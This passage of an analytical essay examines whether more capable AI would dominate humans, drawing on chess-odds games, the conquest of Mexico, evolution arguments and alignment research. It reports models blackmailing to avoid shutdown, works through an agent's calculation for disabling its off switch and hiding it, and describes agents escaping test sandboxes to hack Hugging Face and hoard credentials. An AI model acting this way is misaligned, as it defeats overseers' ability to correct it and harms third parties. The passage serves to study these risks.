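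That is a strict human standard, since the best attempt could come from a different expert on each task. Models' efficiency has also doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend was smooth, a lead of 2.3 times represents about 3.6 months of progress (3 × log₂ 2.3), so a model four months older would have been slightly behind the best expert attempts.

*TasteVal* and *TASTE* test different parts of research, which may be why their results seem to conflict. In *TasteVal*, the model can learn from the result of each experiment before choosing the next one. In *TASTE*, where even the best model fell well short of the estimated human level, the model has to judge whether an idea is worth pursuing before anyone has tried it. AI systems may be better than experts at answering a research question but worse at choosing which question to study.

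In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's own figures on how much its researchers relied on AI agents, and they fit this pattern. The number of experiments per researcher was at a record high, and some teams had stopped holding sessions to solve technical problems because agents now did much of that work. But in most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, a person had to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the work that researchers gave to agents.

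An AI that improves itself in Bostrom's sense would have to do so without those people. Pachocki strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He bases this forecast on internal results that outsiders have not seen, but he also leads the research effort whose success it assumes.

### Biology

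Biology is part of technological research, and it matters here mainly because a small group, or an AI working through people, could use dangerous organisms to do enormous harm. The best experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempted the same tasks in a real laboratory.

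The AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks: 5.2% did so with AI (roughly four people) and 6.6% without it (roughly five). With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62, included both a modest hindrance and a large benefit.

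A language model can explain a procedure perfectly and still not help someone who has unsteady hands or doesn't notice that a sample has gone bad. Much laboratory skill consists of this kind of dexterity and observation, and the trial is good evidence that high scores on written biology tests do not automatically lead to practical success.

The trial is weaker evidence about the present, because the models date from mid-2025. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) shows that Anthropic treats that later model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons. In November the company judged that its more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers new weapons. The trial also involved only beginners. An expert who already has the practical skills might gain much more from a model that supplies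 missing knowledge or designs.

### How far the abilities come together

AI systems already outperform the best individuals at parts of two strategic abilities. They choose and interpret AI experiments more efficiently than experts, and they can search software for flaws and attack networks faster than any person could. In technological research, AI's mathematical results of 2026 also surpass what human specialists had achieved on the same problems, though mathematics is only one part of developing a new technology. In persuasion, AI has beaten ordinary people in short debates but has not yet been shown to beat professionals. None of these results comes close to Bostrom's standard, which requires a system to exceed the rest of civilisation combined.

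In economic productivity, the best system still falls short of the relevant professional on most projects in the Remote Labor Index. But a system could earn money by taking only the work it is good at and doing many jobs at once.

Strategy is probably the largest gap and the hardest to measure. Computers have long beaten people at games of strategy, but those games have fixed rules and finish in hours. A plan to gain power would have to last for months or years against opponents who could change the rules, as the stock-market example suggests. Developers can't run thousands of practice attempts at such a plan, so they can't use the usual method of training an AI to a superhuman level. Agents play a limited role in OpenAI's high-level planning, which suggests that they are still weak at it, although researchers might also keep that work for themselves because they enjoy it or don't trust anyone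 else with it.

These strengths increasingly occur in the same system. GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model that people use for writing, coding and science, broke into AISI's hardest practice network every time but scored below chance on *TASTE*. Claude Opus 5.5 outdid the best expert attempts in *TasteVal* but failed on nearly four in five freelance projects. A very able person would seldom be so far ahead in one kind of work and so unreliable in another.

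The abilities also don't all have to be in one model. Carlsmith's first condition allows for many smaller systems working together, just as a company doesn't need an accountant who can also write software. A group of AI agents could give each task to whichever model did it best, and hire people for the rest. The group would have fewer gaps in its abilities than any single member, but it would still need strategic ability to decide what each member should do.

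## What else it takes to turn ability into control

According to premise 4, AI systems that exceed humans in the relevant abilities will gain control over them. But a system that excelled at all six abilities on Bostrom's list might still run on someone else's computers, with no money and no way to send messages without its owner's approval. Ability makes power easier to gain and use, but power over people also depends on resources and permissions that other people usually hold.

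### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for separating ability from control. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that it matters more than intelligence for AI's effects on society. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but have vastly more power because they have better knowledge and technology. This fits the evidence that humans owe their position largely to cumulative culture.

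Dominance requires the power to change things, so a capable system with little of that power could not dominate anyone. The power alone is not enough, since even cyanobacteria have it.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared loss of control as two steps: more capable AI systems gain more power, and that power then leads to people losing control. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment to try to make powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they would rather stop capable systems from gaining so much power, for example by giving each one only the permissions its task requires.

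They also object to comparing AI with unaided people. They think it isn't useful to call AI smarter than "people acting with the help of AI", because humans can absorb other intelligences into their own as tools. They make an exception for tasks such as chess, where speed matters so much that a human partner can hardly do better than accept the computer's moves, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like this. In forecasting elections, for instance, chance limits how well anyone can do, and they think trained people are already close to that limit.

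In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the newsletter writer oliviahelens replies that the human team wins this comparison by definition, since every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the team. As a warning, oliviahelens cites Garry Kasparov, who promoted chess teams of one human and one computer after losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and argued until at least 2017 that they beat the strongest computers alone. By oliviahelens's account, the human had stopped contributing anything by about 2013. Speed was not people's main difficulty in proving theorems or predicting protein structures, oliviahelens adds, yet AI has surpassed them there too.

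AI's mathematical results in 2026 support that last point. Narayanan and Kapoor's other main prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This is harder to judge. The studies that measured changes in political opinion don't test it, because participants lost nothing by changing their opinions.

A person with AI tools is the right comparison for premise 4 only if the tools work for that person. A chess player who accepts every move a program suggests can still turn it off, but has no reason to, because the program plainly plays to win. Someone who relies this heavily on an AI adviser for military strategy may be unable to tell whether the advice serves their side. The person and the adviser would be very capable together, but the person's authority would depend on the adviser's alignment.

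### AI as a social technology

In *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi go further and call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They class AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracy as a social technology, a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people. The paper builds on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), an article they wrote with two colleagues.

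These institutions work by simplifying. A price condenses information about supply and demand into one number, so someone can buy copper wire without knowing anything about mines. A census similarly condenses information about a population for a government. According to Farrell and Shalizi, a language model simplifies an enormous body of text and connects its users with the people who wrote that text, though the users seem to be dealing only with a machine. Such technologies let people with limited minds solve problems together on a large scale.

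On this view, the important question is which people gain power from AI. This is only partly reassuring, because Farrell and Shalizi also write that markets and bureaucracies have displaced older forms of social organisation and often operate without regard for the people they affect. AI could similarly reduce most people's control over their lives. That would not be dominance in the sense used here, because nothing would be deciding their fate on purpose.

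The account that classes AI systems with libraries and markets fits a chatbot that summarises documents better than it fits a hacking agent, which makes plans even if all its knowledge comes from human writing. Even if we class such an agent that way, we still don't know what it could do with a bank account.

### Clever people and powerful people

The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor concludes that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, because people also need courage and goals. People often cite the fact that the cleverest people seldom run countries as evidence that intelligence brings little power, a point the reply credits to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It answers that powerful people hire others, such as physicists, for the cleverness they lack themselves. A computer needs no courage, its users give it goals, and it could hire people or other AI systems.

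The scientists who developed the atomic bomb did not control its use. In July 1945, about 70 scientists from the American project signed a petition urging President Truman not to use it on Japan before announcing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. Their knowledge had made the weapon possible, but the government owned the factories, commanded the aircraft and made the decision.

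Presidents have power over physicists, which suggests that an official position matters more than a modest lead in intelligence. But the gap in ability between the two is very small compared with the gap between humans and gorillas. Physicists and presidents can both read, plan years ahead and understand what the other is doing. Their example is much weaker evidence about what happens when one side cannot follow the other's plans at all.

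### The other requirements for control

Carlsmith lists many things an AI system might need to gain power, and stresses that seeking power is a long way from getting it. The table below combines several of these with other things that human organisations need.

| Requirement | Use | Main obstacle for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Renting computers, paying people | Banks check who their customers are |
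| Machines | Running copies, acting in the physical world | Other people own the chips, factories and robots |
| Energy | Powering the machines | Human operators can cut the supply |
| Access | Entering accounts, networks and buildings | Passwords, permissions and guards |
| Allies | Doing work that machines cannot | People may refuse, or report the system |
| Legal standing | Owning property, making contracts | A person or company usually has to act for it |
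| Time | Finishing before opponents react | Building and testing things is slow |

One resource can often be used to get another, and a system that earned its money by selling useful services might never need to break a law. But some resources, such as power stations, are hard to acquire unnoticed, even for a system hiding behind a shell company. Carlsmith points out that a factory for making advanced chips costs billions of dollars, and that retraining a frontier AI system might take as much computing power as the original training.

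### Speed, copying and borrowed access

AI systems have some advantages that no human has had. Carlsmith compares the brain with computers in a footnote that draws on Bostrom. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor can run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Signals in the brain travel at up to a few hundred metres a second, and optical signals between computers can travel about a million times faster. The brain must fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse.

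These figures show that biology limits human brains in ways that need not limit machines. They do not mean that an AI thinks ten million times faster than a person, because a large language model performs billions of calculations to produce a single word.

Copying may matter more than speed. Once developers have trained one capable system, they can run as many copies as they have computers for, whereas a government that wanted another thousand expert negotiators would have to find and train them. Carlsmith also expects copies to share information and coordinate much better than human groups do. But copies all have the same weaknesses, which a thousand human negotiators would not. The trick that defeats the Go program KataGo would defeat every copy of it.

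AI systems also do not have to acquire everything in the table themselves, because their owners give them much of it. A company that wants an AI agent to buy advertising has to give it a budget, and one that wants it to repair software has to let it change the code. Carlsmith illustrates the pressure to grant such resources and access with genetically engineered chimpanzees much cleverer than people. At first, scientists confine them to a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment. But the chimpanzees can design vaccines, win elections and plan military campaigns. Some people would use them despite the danger, and those who refused would lose elections or fall behind their competitors.

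Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power. The two are different, but the best reply is that people have a reason to give power to capable systems, because a system that isn't allowed to do anything is not very useful. Owners can take that power back as long as they notice a problem and can still manage without the system.

### Skill against material in chess

Chess offers a way to measure how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. Players have ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, the stronger player's expected score per game is

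1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is that player's rating advantage. Now suppose the stronger player starts without one of their pieces, and that this handicap costs them the equivalent of h rating points. An advantage of a points is then worth only d = a − h.

With an advantage of 1,000 points, the results are as follows.

| Handicap in rating points | Remaining advantage | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
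| 0 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 600 | 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 200 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1,400 | −400 | 0.09 |

The first 600 points of handicap lower the expected score by only about 0.09, but the next 400 lower it by 0.41. A much stronger player can therefore accept a large handicap and still nearly always win, until the handicap approaches the size of the lead.

Human players have tested this against Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two matches in which the program started without a knight. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara won six games, drew two and lost two. That December Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, won one, drew seven and lost six. Between the matches, the developers replaced Leela's ordinary neural network with one trained for such games.

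Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, did no better. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run the project, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that Nakamura lost 14–2 when Leela started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. In both blitz matches, each player had three minutes plus two seconds a move. Nakamura drew an even faster match in which Leela started without a queen.

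In a 2026 blitz challenge, the chess engine Leela started without its queen against opponents who were missing only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the allowed speeds. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead of Leela, by 20–14.

People do much better when they have time to think. At a Jerusalem chess club in November 2025, each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela still played at blitz speed. Starting without a rook, Leela scored 22 points from 31 games against opponents with an average rating of 2,166. By the rating formula, it played like someone rated about 2,321. In blitz against leading grandmasters, with the same handicap, it had played like someone rated 2,909. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) attributes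 the gap of about 600 points to the humans' extra time.

The same report estimates that Leela, playing slow games without a rook, would be an even match for a player rated about 2,400. If so, a grandmaster rated 2,700 should beat it easily, since the rating formula gives Leela an expected score of only about 0.15 points a game. The best chess programs are far stronger than any human, but an extra rook and enough time to think can make up the difference for a grandmaster.

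Leela also plays these games worse if it searches too far ahead. Kaufman explains in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that a deep search rates every move as hopeless, so the program picks whichever would hold out longest against a perfect opponent. With a shallower search, it can still choose moves that a human might answer badly. Leela overcomes its missing pieces partly by exploiting typical human mistakes, and a capable AI system in a weak position would probably need to do the same in a conflict with people.

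### How the world differs from chess

Both chess players can see the whole board, but in most real conflicts each side hides things from the other. An AI system might not know which of its accounts investigators were watching. People might not know there was a conflict at all, and then they would not use their advantages. Chance also plays a larger part in real conflicts than in chess, which helps the weaker side.

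Physical delays limit what fast thinking can achieve. Suppose a plan takes a human team 12 months of thinking and three months of waiting for equipment, 15 months in all. A system that thinks 50 times as fast would finish the thinking in about a week, but the plan would still take more than three months. Thinking 1,000 times as fast would save only about another week. Speed helps far more in hacking, where there is little to wait for, than in building a factory.

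Chess also has only two players, and neither can change the rules. Outside chess, people losing to an AI system could call for help, use other AI systems against it or cut off its electricity. But the system could find helpers too, and people who expected to profit from its success might protect it.

### The conquest of Mexico

The Spanish conquest of Mexico is a useful test because a small group with better technology defeated a much larger one, although neither had better brains. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers and 16 horses. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, was probably larger than any city in Spain. The Spaniards had steel swords, guns and ocean-going ships. Just over two years after landing, they held what was left of the city.

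The Spaniards' technology was not enough by itself to conquer the Aztecs. In the summer of 1520, the people of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, drove them out, killing hundreds of Spaniards and many of their local allies. Cortés recovered because Tlaxcala, a state that had long fought the Aztecs, sheltered the survivors. In the final siege, some 900 Spaniards fought alongside tens of thousands of local allies. Cortés controlled the lake around the city with 13 small warships, but he had relied on Tlaxcalan porters to carry the parts over the mountains.

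Disease also helped Cortés. In 1520 smallpox reached central Mexico, where nobody had immunity, and killed huge numbers of people. It killed Cuitlahuac, the new Aztec ruler, after only about 80 days in power. The Spaniards had not planned the epidemic, which also killed many of Cortés's allies.

A later expedition shows what could happen without these advantages. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men, armed much as Cortés's men had been, inland from the Florida coast. They found no lasting allies and lost contact with their ships. Only four of them reached Mexico, eight years later.

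These cases support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that technology and organisation bring more power than brains do, but they are still worrying. Many of Cortés's allies joined him to escape Aztec demands for tribute, and saw the Spaniards as a useful force in a local war. They could not foresee how many ships and settlers would follow. Tlaxcala kept some privileges after the victory, but the Spanish crown came to rule its allies as well as its enemies. A government or company that used AI systems to defeat a rival could make a similar mistake by judging the systems on their current strength and overlooking how quickly they could multiply.

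### When ability is likely to become control

Premise 4 is too strong as a general rule. The Jerusalem games and Narváez's expedition show that superior skill or technology can fail against opponents with enough resources and time. The premise is much more plausible when an AI system has a very large lead over the best human teams and the AI tools they use, and already has much of what it needs.

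An AI system's chance of winning also depends on the kind of conflict. It is best where the work takes place on computers, results come quickly and people cannot easily see what the system is doing. It is worse if the system has to build something large in the physical world, or if its opponents notice early and act together. Rivalry between people can turn a poor position into a good one, as it did for Cortés.

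A single AI system in a closely watched laboratory is unlikely to gain control, even if it reasons better than anyone there. A large number of less capable systems that already ran a country's banks, factories and power grid would be in a far stronger position, particularly if nobody remembered how to do that work without AI.

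## Whether AI systems would act as a rival species

Because people can try to choose what AI systems want, the gorilla comparison gives little support to Premise 5, that AI systems with control over people would not use that control as humans wish. Some developers write down the character they are aiming for. *Claude's Constitution*, for example, describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. The company uses the document in training but concedes that the models' behaviour might not always match it.

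### Evolved and designed motives

In a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in human evolution because clever primates could gain social rank and so have more offspring. Intelligence is a means of reaching goals and, like horns, does not create a desire for power. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct. AI systems did not evolve that way, so LeCun and Zador expect them to serve whatever goals people set.

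Asian elephants are one of LeCun and Zador's examples. Females live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Males are presumably not much cleverer than females, so something other than intelligence must explain the difference, and LeCun and Zador suggest testosterone. LeCun has also pointed out that politicians often have staff who are cleverer than they are but don't want their jobs.

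This is a good argument against the idea that any sufficiently clever machine would want to rule. But humans came to control gorillas without needing a drive to dominate them, and most people who cleared gorilla forest just wanted farmland.

The argument also assumes that developers can reliably choose an AI system's goals. Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed" and that nobody fully understands the result. He distinguishes goal alignment (trying to accomplish a given goal) from value alignment (holding to general principles even when instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar). A system with very good goal alignment could still do terrible things to accomplish its goal.

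Language models can also pick up human motives from the writing they are trained on, much of which is about ambition, revenge and the fear of death. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's older Claude models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, which did not prepare the models to act on their own. The models seem to have treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in science fiction. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A model may therefore act as if it had a survival instinct even though it never evolved one.

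### Reasons to gain power

The main reply to LeCun and Zador is that an agent with almost any goal has reasons to gain resources and avoid being stopped. Bostrom and others call this *instrumental convergence*, because agents with very different goals would converge on the same useful means. Suppose a charity tells an AI agent to raise as much money as possible for mosquito nets by the end of the year.

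1. The agent compares plans by how much money each is likely to raise.
2. If the charity switches the agent off in June, it will raise nothing after that. Plans that keep it running therefore tend to look better.
3. If the charity tells it to raise money for trees instead, it will raise less for nets. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change.
4. More computing power and access to more bank accounts would help with most plans.
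5. People might object to all this, so the agent has a reason to hide it.

The agent does not need to fear death or enjoy power. Steps 2 to 5 would be much the same if its goal were to cure a disease or win an election.

Whether it would act on these reasons depends partly on its abilities. Suppose it expects to raise $10 million if it runs all year, but thinks there is a 40% chance that the charity will switch it off halfway through, when it has raised $5 million. If it does nothing, it can expect to raise 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = $8 million. It could instead try to disable the off switch at the start of the year. If it succeeded, it would raise the full $10 million, but if it failed, the charity would shut it down at once, with nothing raised. If its chance of success is p, it can expect to raise 10p million dollars, so the attempt is worthwhile only if p is above 80%.

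An agent with a 50% chance of successfully tampering with the switch would leave it alone and appear perfectly obedient, but might tamper with it if its hacking skills improved. AI systems that behave well while people are in control may not continue to do so once they have control themselves. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who had to guess how his daughters would behave once he had given them his power.

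The argument's weakest assumption is that the agent cares only about money for nets. If it considered tampering with the switch worse than losing $2 million, it would leave the switch alone even if tampering were certain to succeed. An agent with a ten-minute task would also gain little by staying switched on for a year. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, quotes an early version of the argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who wrote that AIs will have a strong drive towards self-preservation "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise". The disagreement is therefore largely about how well developers can build AIs without that drive.

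One model in the blackmail tests reasoned much as step 2 predicts. Its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests, and nobody had told it to value its own survival. It learned that a man who was about to decommission it was having an affair. Kutasov and colleagues quote its reasoning that decommissioning "would permanently end that capability". It then decided to use the affair as leverage. Researchers had designed the scenario to tempt the model, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

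### Competition as natural selection

LeCun and Zador find it reassuring that AI systems have not been through natural selection. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition between companies and between countries will now subject them to it.

Natural selection can occur without genes. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, it requires only that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI development meets these conditions because companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

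Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems, meaning systems whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would not last long. Similarly, one company might tell its AI agents never to break the law, while a rival tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agents have more options, so they will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy them. Even if some developers built altruistic systems, less altruistic ones could drive them out of the market. This could happen quickly, because developers can produce a new generation of software much faster than animals can breed.

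Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion, because dog breeding also meets them. Breeders have killed dogs that attacked people, or stopped them from reproducing, so many breeds are meek and obedient. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and feral if they escape that control. By this standard, AI systems are still domesticated. People at OpenAI decided to build GPT-5; it did not arise from GPT-4 copying itself and competing in the wild.

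Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

They accept that domesticated systems could be unsafe. People have bred some dogs to be aggressive, and an army could similarly select AI systems for their ability to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power, could well evolve to be selfish and resist being switched off.

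Boudry and Friederich describe the present situation better, because people still decide which models to train, copy and sell. Hendrycks has the stronger case about what those people reward. Breeders can select only for traits they notice, and may get others they did not want, as when breeding bulldogs for flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe. AI developers select for test scores and sales, and Hendrycks points out that a product can succeed by only appearing useful.

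AI systems might also deceive the people who select them, which dogs can hardly do. Boudry and Friederich consider a system that understands what its developers want and hides its selfishness from them. They answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so deception cannot explain how it became selfish. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, whose argument requires that selection produce the selfishness. It is much less reassuring about premise 5, because an agent such as the charity's fundraiser could have a reason to deceive people without any evolution. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave that argument aside.

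The comparison with airlines has a weakness too. An airline that crashes a plane kills its own customers, and its other customers can see what happened and switch airlines. The victims of a dangerous AI system might have no connection with the company that built it, so the company's customers would have less reason to leave.

### Dogs, horses, honeyguides and babies

Butler thought machines would treat humans as humans treat their dogs and horses, which would often mean treating them well. Many dogs live longer and more comfortably than wolves. But owners decide where a dog lives, whether it has puppies and when a vet puts it down. A future like this would be pleasant for some people, but humans would have lost control of it.

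Even if people at first lived well alongside more capable AI systems, that might not last. Horses did well as long as people needed their work, and in about 1920 the United States had about 25 million horses and mules. By 1960, after tractors and lorries had replaced most of them, it had about 3 million. Farmers had not become hostile to horses, but they stopped breeding animals they no longer needed.

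Wild species can also benefit from people without giving up control of their lives. In parts of Africa, birds called greater honeyguides lead people to bees' nests. The birds are good at finding nests but bad at opening them, so people break in and take the honey, and the birds eat the wax. Neither side has to care about the other, because each has something the other wants. The partnership has faded in places where people now buy sugar instead.

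AI systems currently need people far more than people need honeyguides, the birds that lead them to wild honey. This gives people bargaining power, but only until machines can build and maintain themselves. A bargain based on mutual need would therefore be least reliable when AI systems were most powerful.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that they would care about humans whether or not humans were useful to them. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. Evolution has made the mother care about her baby, so she finds its crying hard to ignore even though it cannot force her to do anything.

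A baby has only limited control over its mother. It can get her to feed it at night, but she decides where they live and whether it gets vaccinated, even if it screams. In the sense of dominance used here, the mother dominates the baby and uses her power for its benefit. Babies also grow up and make their own decisions, whereas people might remain dependent on AI systems permanently.

The example of a mother and her baby does show that a much more capable being can reliably look after a weaker one. Mothers are motivated to do this because, over millions of years, those who neglected their babies left fewer descendants. Developers would have to produce a similar motive in AI systems in a few years of training, and it would have to extend to a different kind of being. Parental care in nature is usually much narrower. A male lion, for example, may protect his own cubs and kill another male's.

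Even an AI system completely devoted to humans might not help them as much as it could. In a thought experiment by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, humans are aligned with ants and do whatever the ants would want, given the ants' own understanding. The humans help with tasks such as building bridges and defending the colony, but they never investigate the world scientifically, because ants have no concept of science. People might similarly be unable to ask a superintelligent system for the things that would benefit them most.

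Dogs are safe for people mainly because people control their breeding, and honeyguides cooperate because they get something in return. If AI systems became far more capable than people and no longer needed them, people could not depend on either arrangement. Hinton's arrangement would still work, but only if training could give AI systems the right motives and those motives lasted.

### What alignment training has achieved

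Training can change how models behave in situations quite unlike the training. Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4, then measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rates and the amount of training data in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

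| Training data | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in similar tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set with explanations | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advising people on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about zero |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone had surprisingly little effect. Examples that also gave the reasons worked much better. In the most efficient training data, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, whereas in the tests the AI had to decide what to do itself. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader check for misbehaviour.

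In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Such stories seem to help reduce the behavior, which science fiction may have helped to cause.

Training has also reduced other failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten kinds of failure.

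These results count against any version of premise 5 in which developers have no influence over what AI systems do. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) describes most current models as "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. The motives behind good behaviour might also be quite unlike human ones. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that strange motives would make a system harder to predict, but not necessarily dangerous.

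The larger doubt is whether good behaviour carries over to untested situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on cases like the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out scenarios in which even Opus 4.5 would choose to do something catastrophic.

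Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging. It said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods carried over to some new situations, while Lindsey described how such training usually turns out.

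Developers are also finding it harder to check what a model is doing, which makes them more likely to choose the wrong model to build on. They have relied heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and Pachocki says that OpenAI can rely on this kind of monitoring less and less.

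### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to be solving hacking exercises on isolated computers. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents looked for the answers elsewhere and shared what they found on a message board they improvised.

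Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew where the attack came from. The disclosure reports more than 17,000 recorded events. The intruders accessed a limited set of internal data and several credentials used by the company's services.

The agents gained nothing by it. Most of them already had the correct answer to their exercise, but they carried on for days because they wrongly believed the scoring system would also check how they had found it.

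Some agents stopped thinking about their own exercises and began to collect passwords, access and information that might help the group, though nobody had given them that aim. This is the clearest real example so far of step 4 in the argument about instrumental reasons, in which an agent with a narrow goal seeks resources that would help with many goals.

OpenAI's account is also relevant to the dispute between Hendrycks and his critics. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, complicated cheating became more common, and training then reinforced it. OpenAI controlled every stage of the agents' training, so they had not gone feral. The company had unintentionally rewarded a trait it did not want, as the breeders of bulldogs did. Domestication may therefore be the right description of AI development, but it is not a very reassuring one.

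The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the agents a "civilization", a description that Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) calls controversial. The agents' messages look like a conversation between people partly because language models communicate in English. The agents divided up the work and helped each other, but they also got in each other's way. Some refused to take part because they judged the hacking unethical, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Pachocki adds that the agents kept to the boundary against manipulating people but ignored other boundaries.

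Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents saw themselves as siding with AI against humanity. They were trying to cheat on a test. The test lacked many of the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. When the company later repeated the exercises with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the agents' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

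Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes four similar incidents. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases during tests, and in a fourth during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. The models were again running without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic blames poor security, motivated reasoning by the models and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

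The picture of a rival species is misleading because Premise 5 does not require AI systems to hate people or to be loyal to each other. A system that controlled a power grid and pursued its task as single-mindedly as these agents did could ignore human wishes without wanting to rule anyone. The incidents make this kind of failure plausible, but they do not show that more capable systems would try to keep control permanently, or that better training would fail to prevent it. OpenAI could still stop the agents, study what they had done and change how it trained the next model. Developers would lose that chance to correct their mistakes if a system could stop them from intervening.

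## Delegating work and decisions to systems that outdo people

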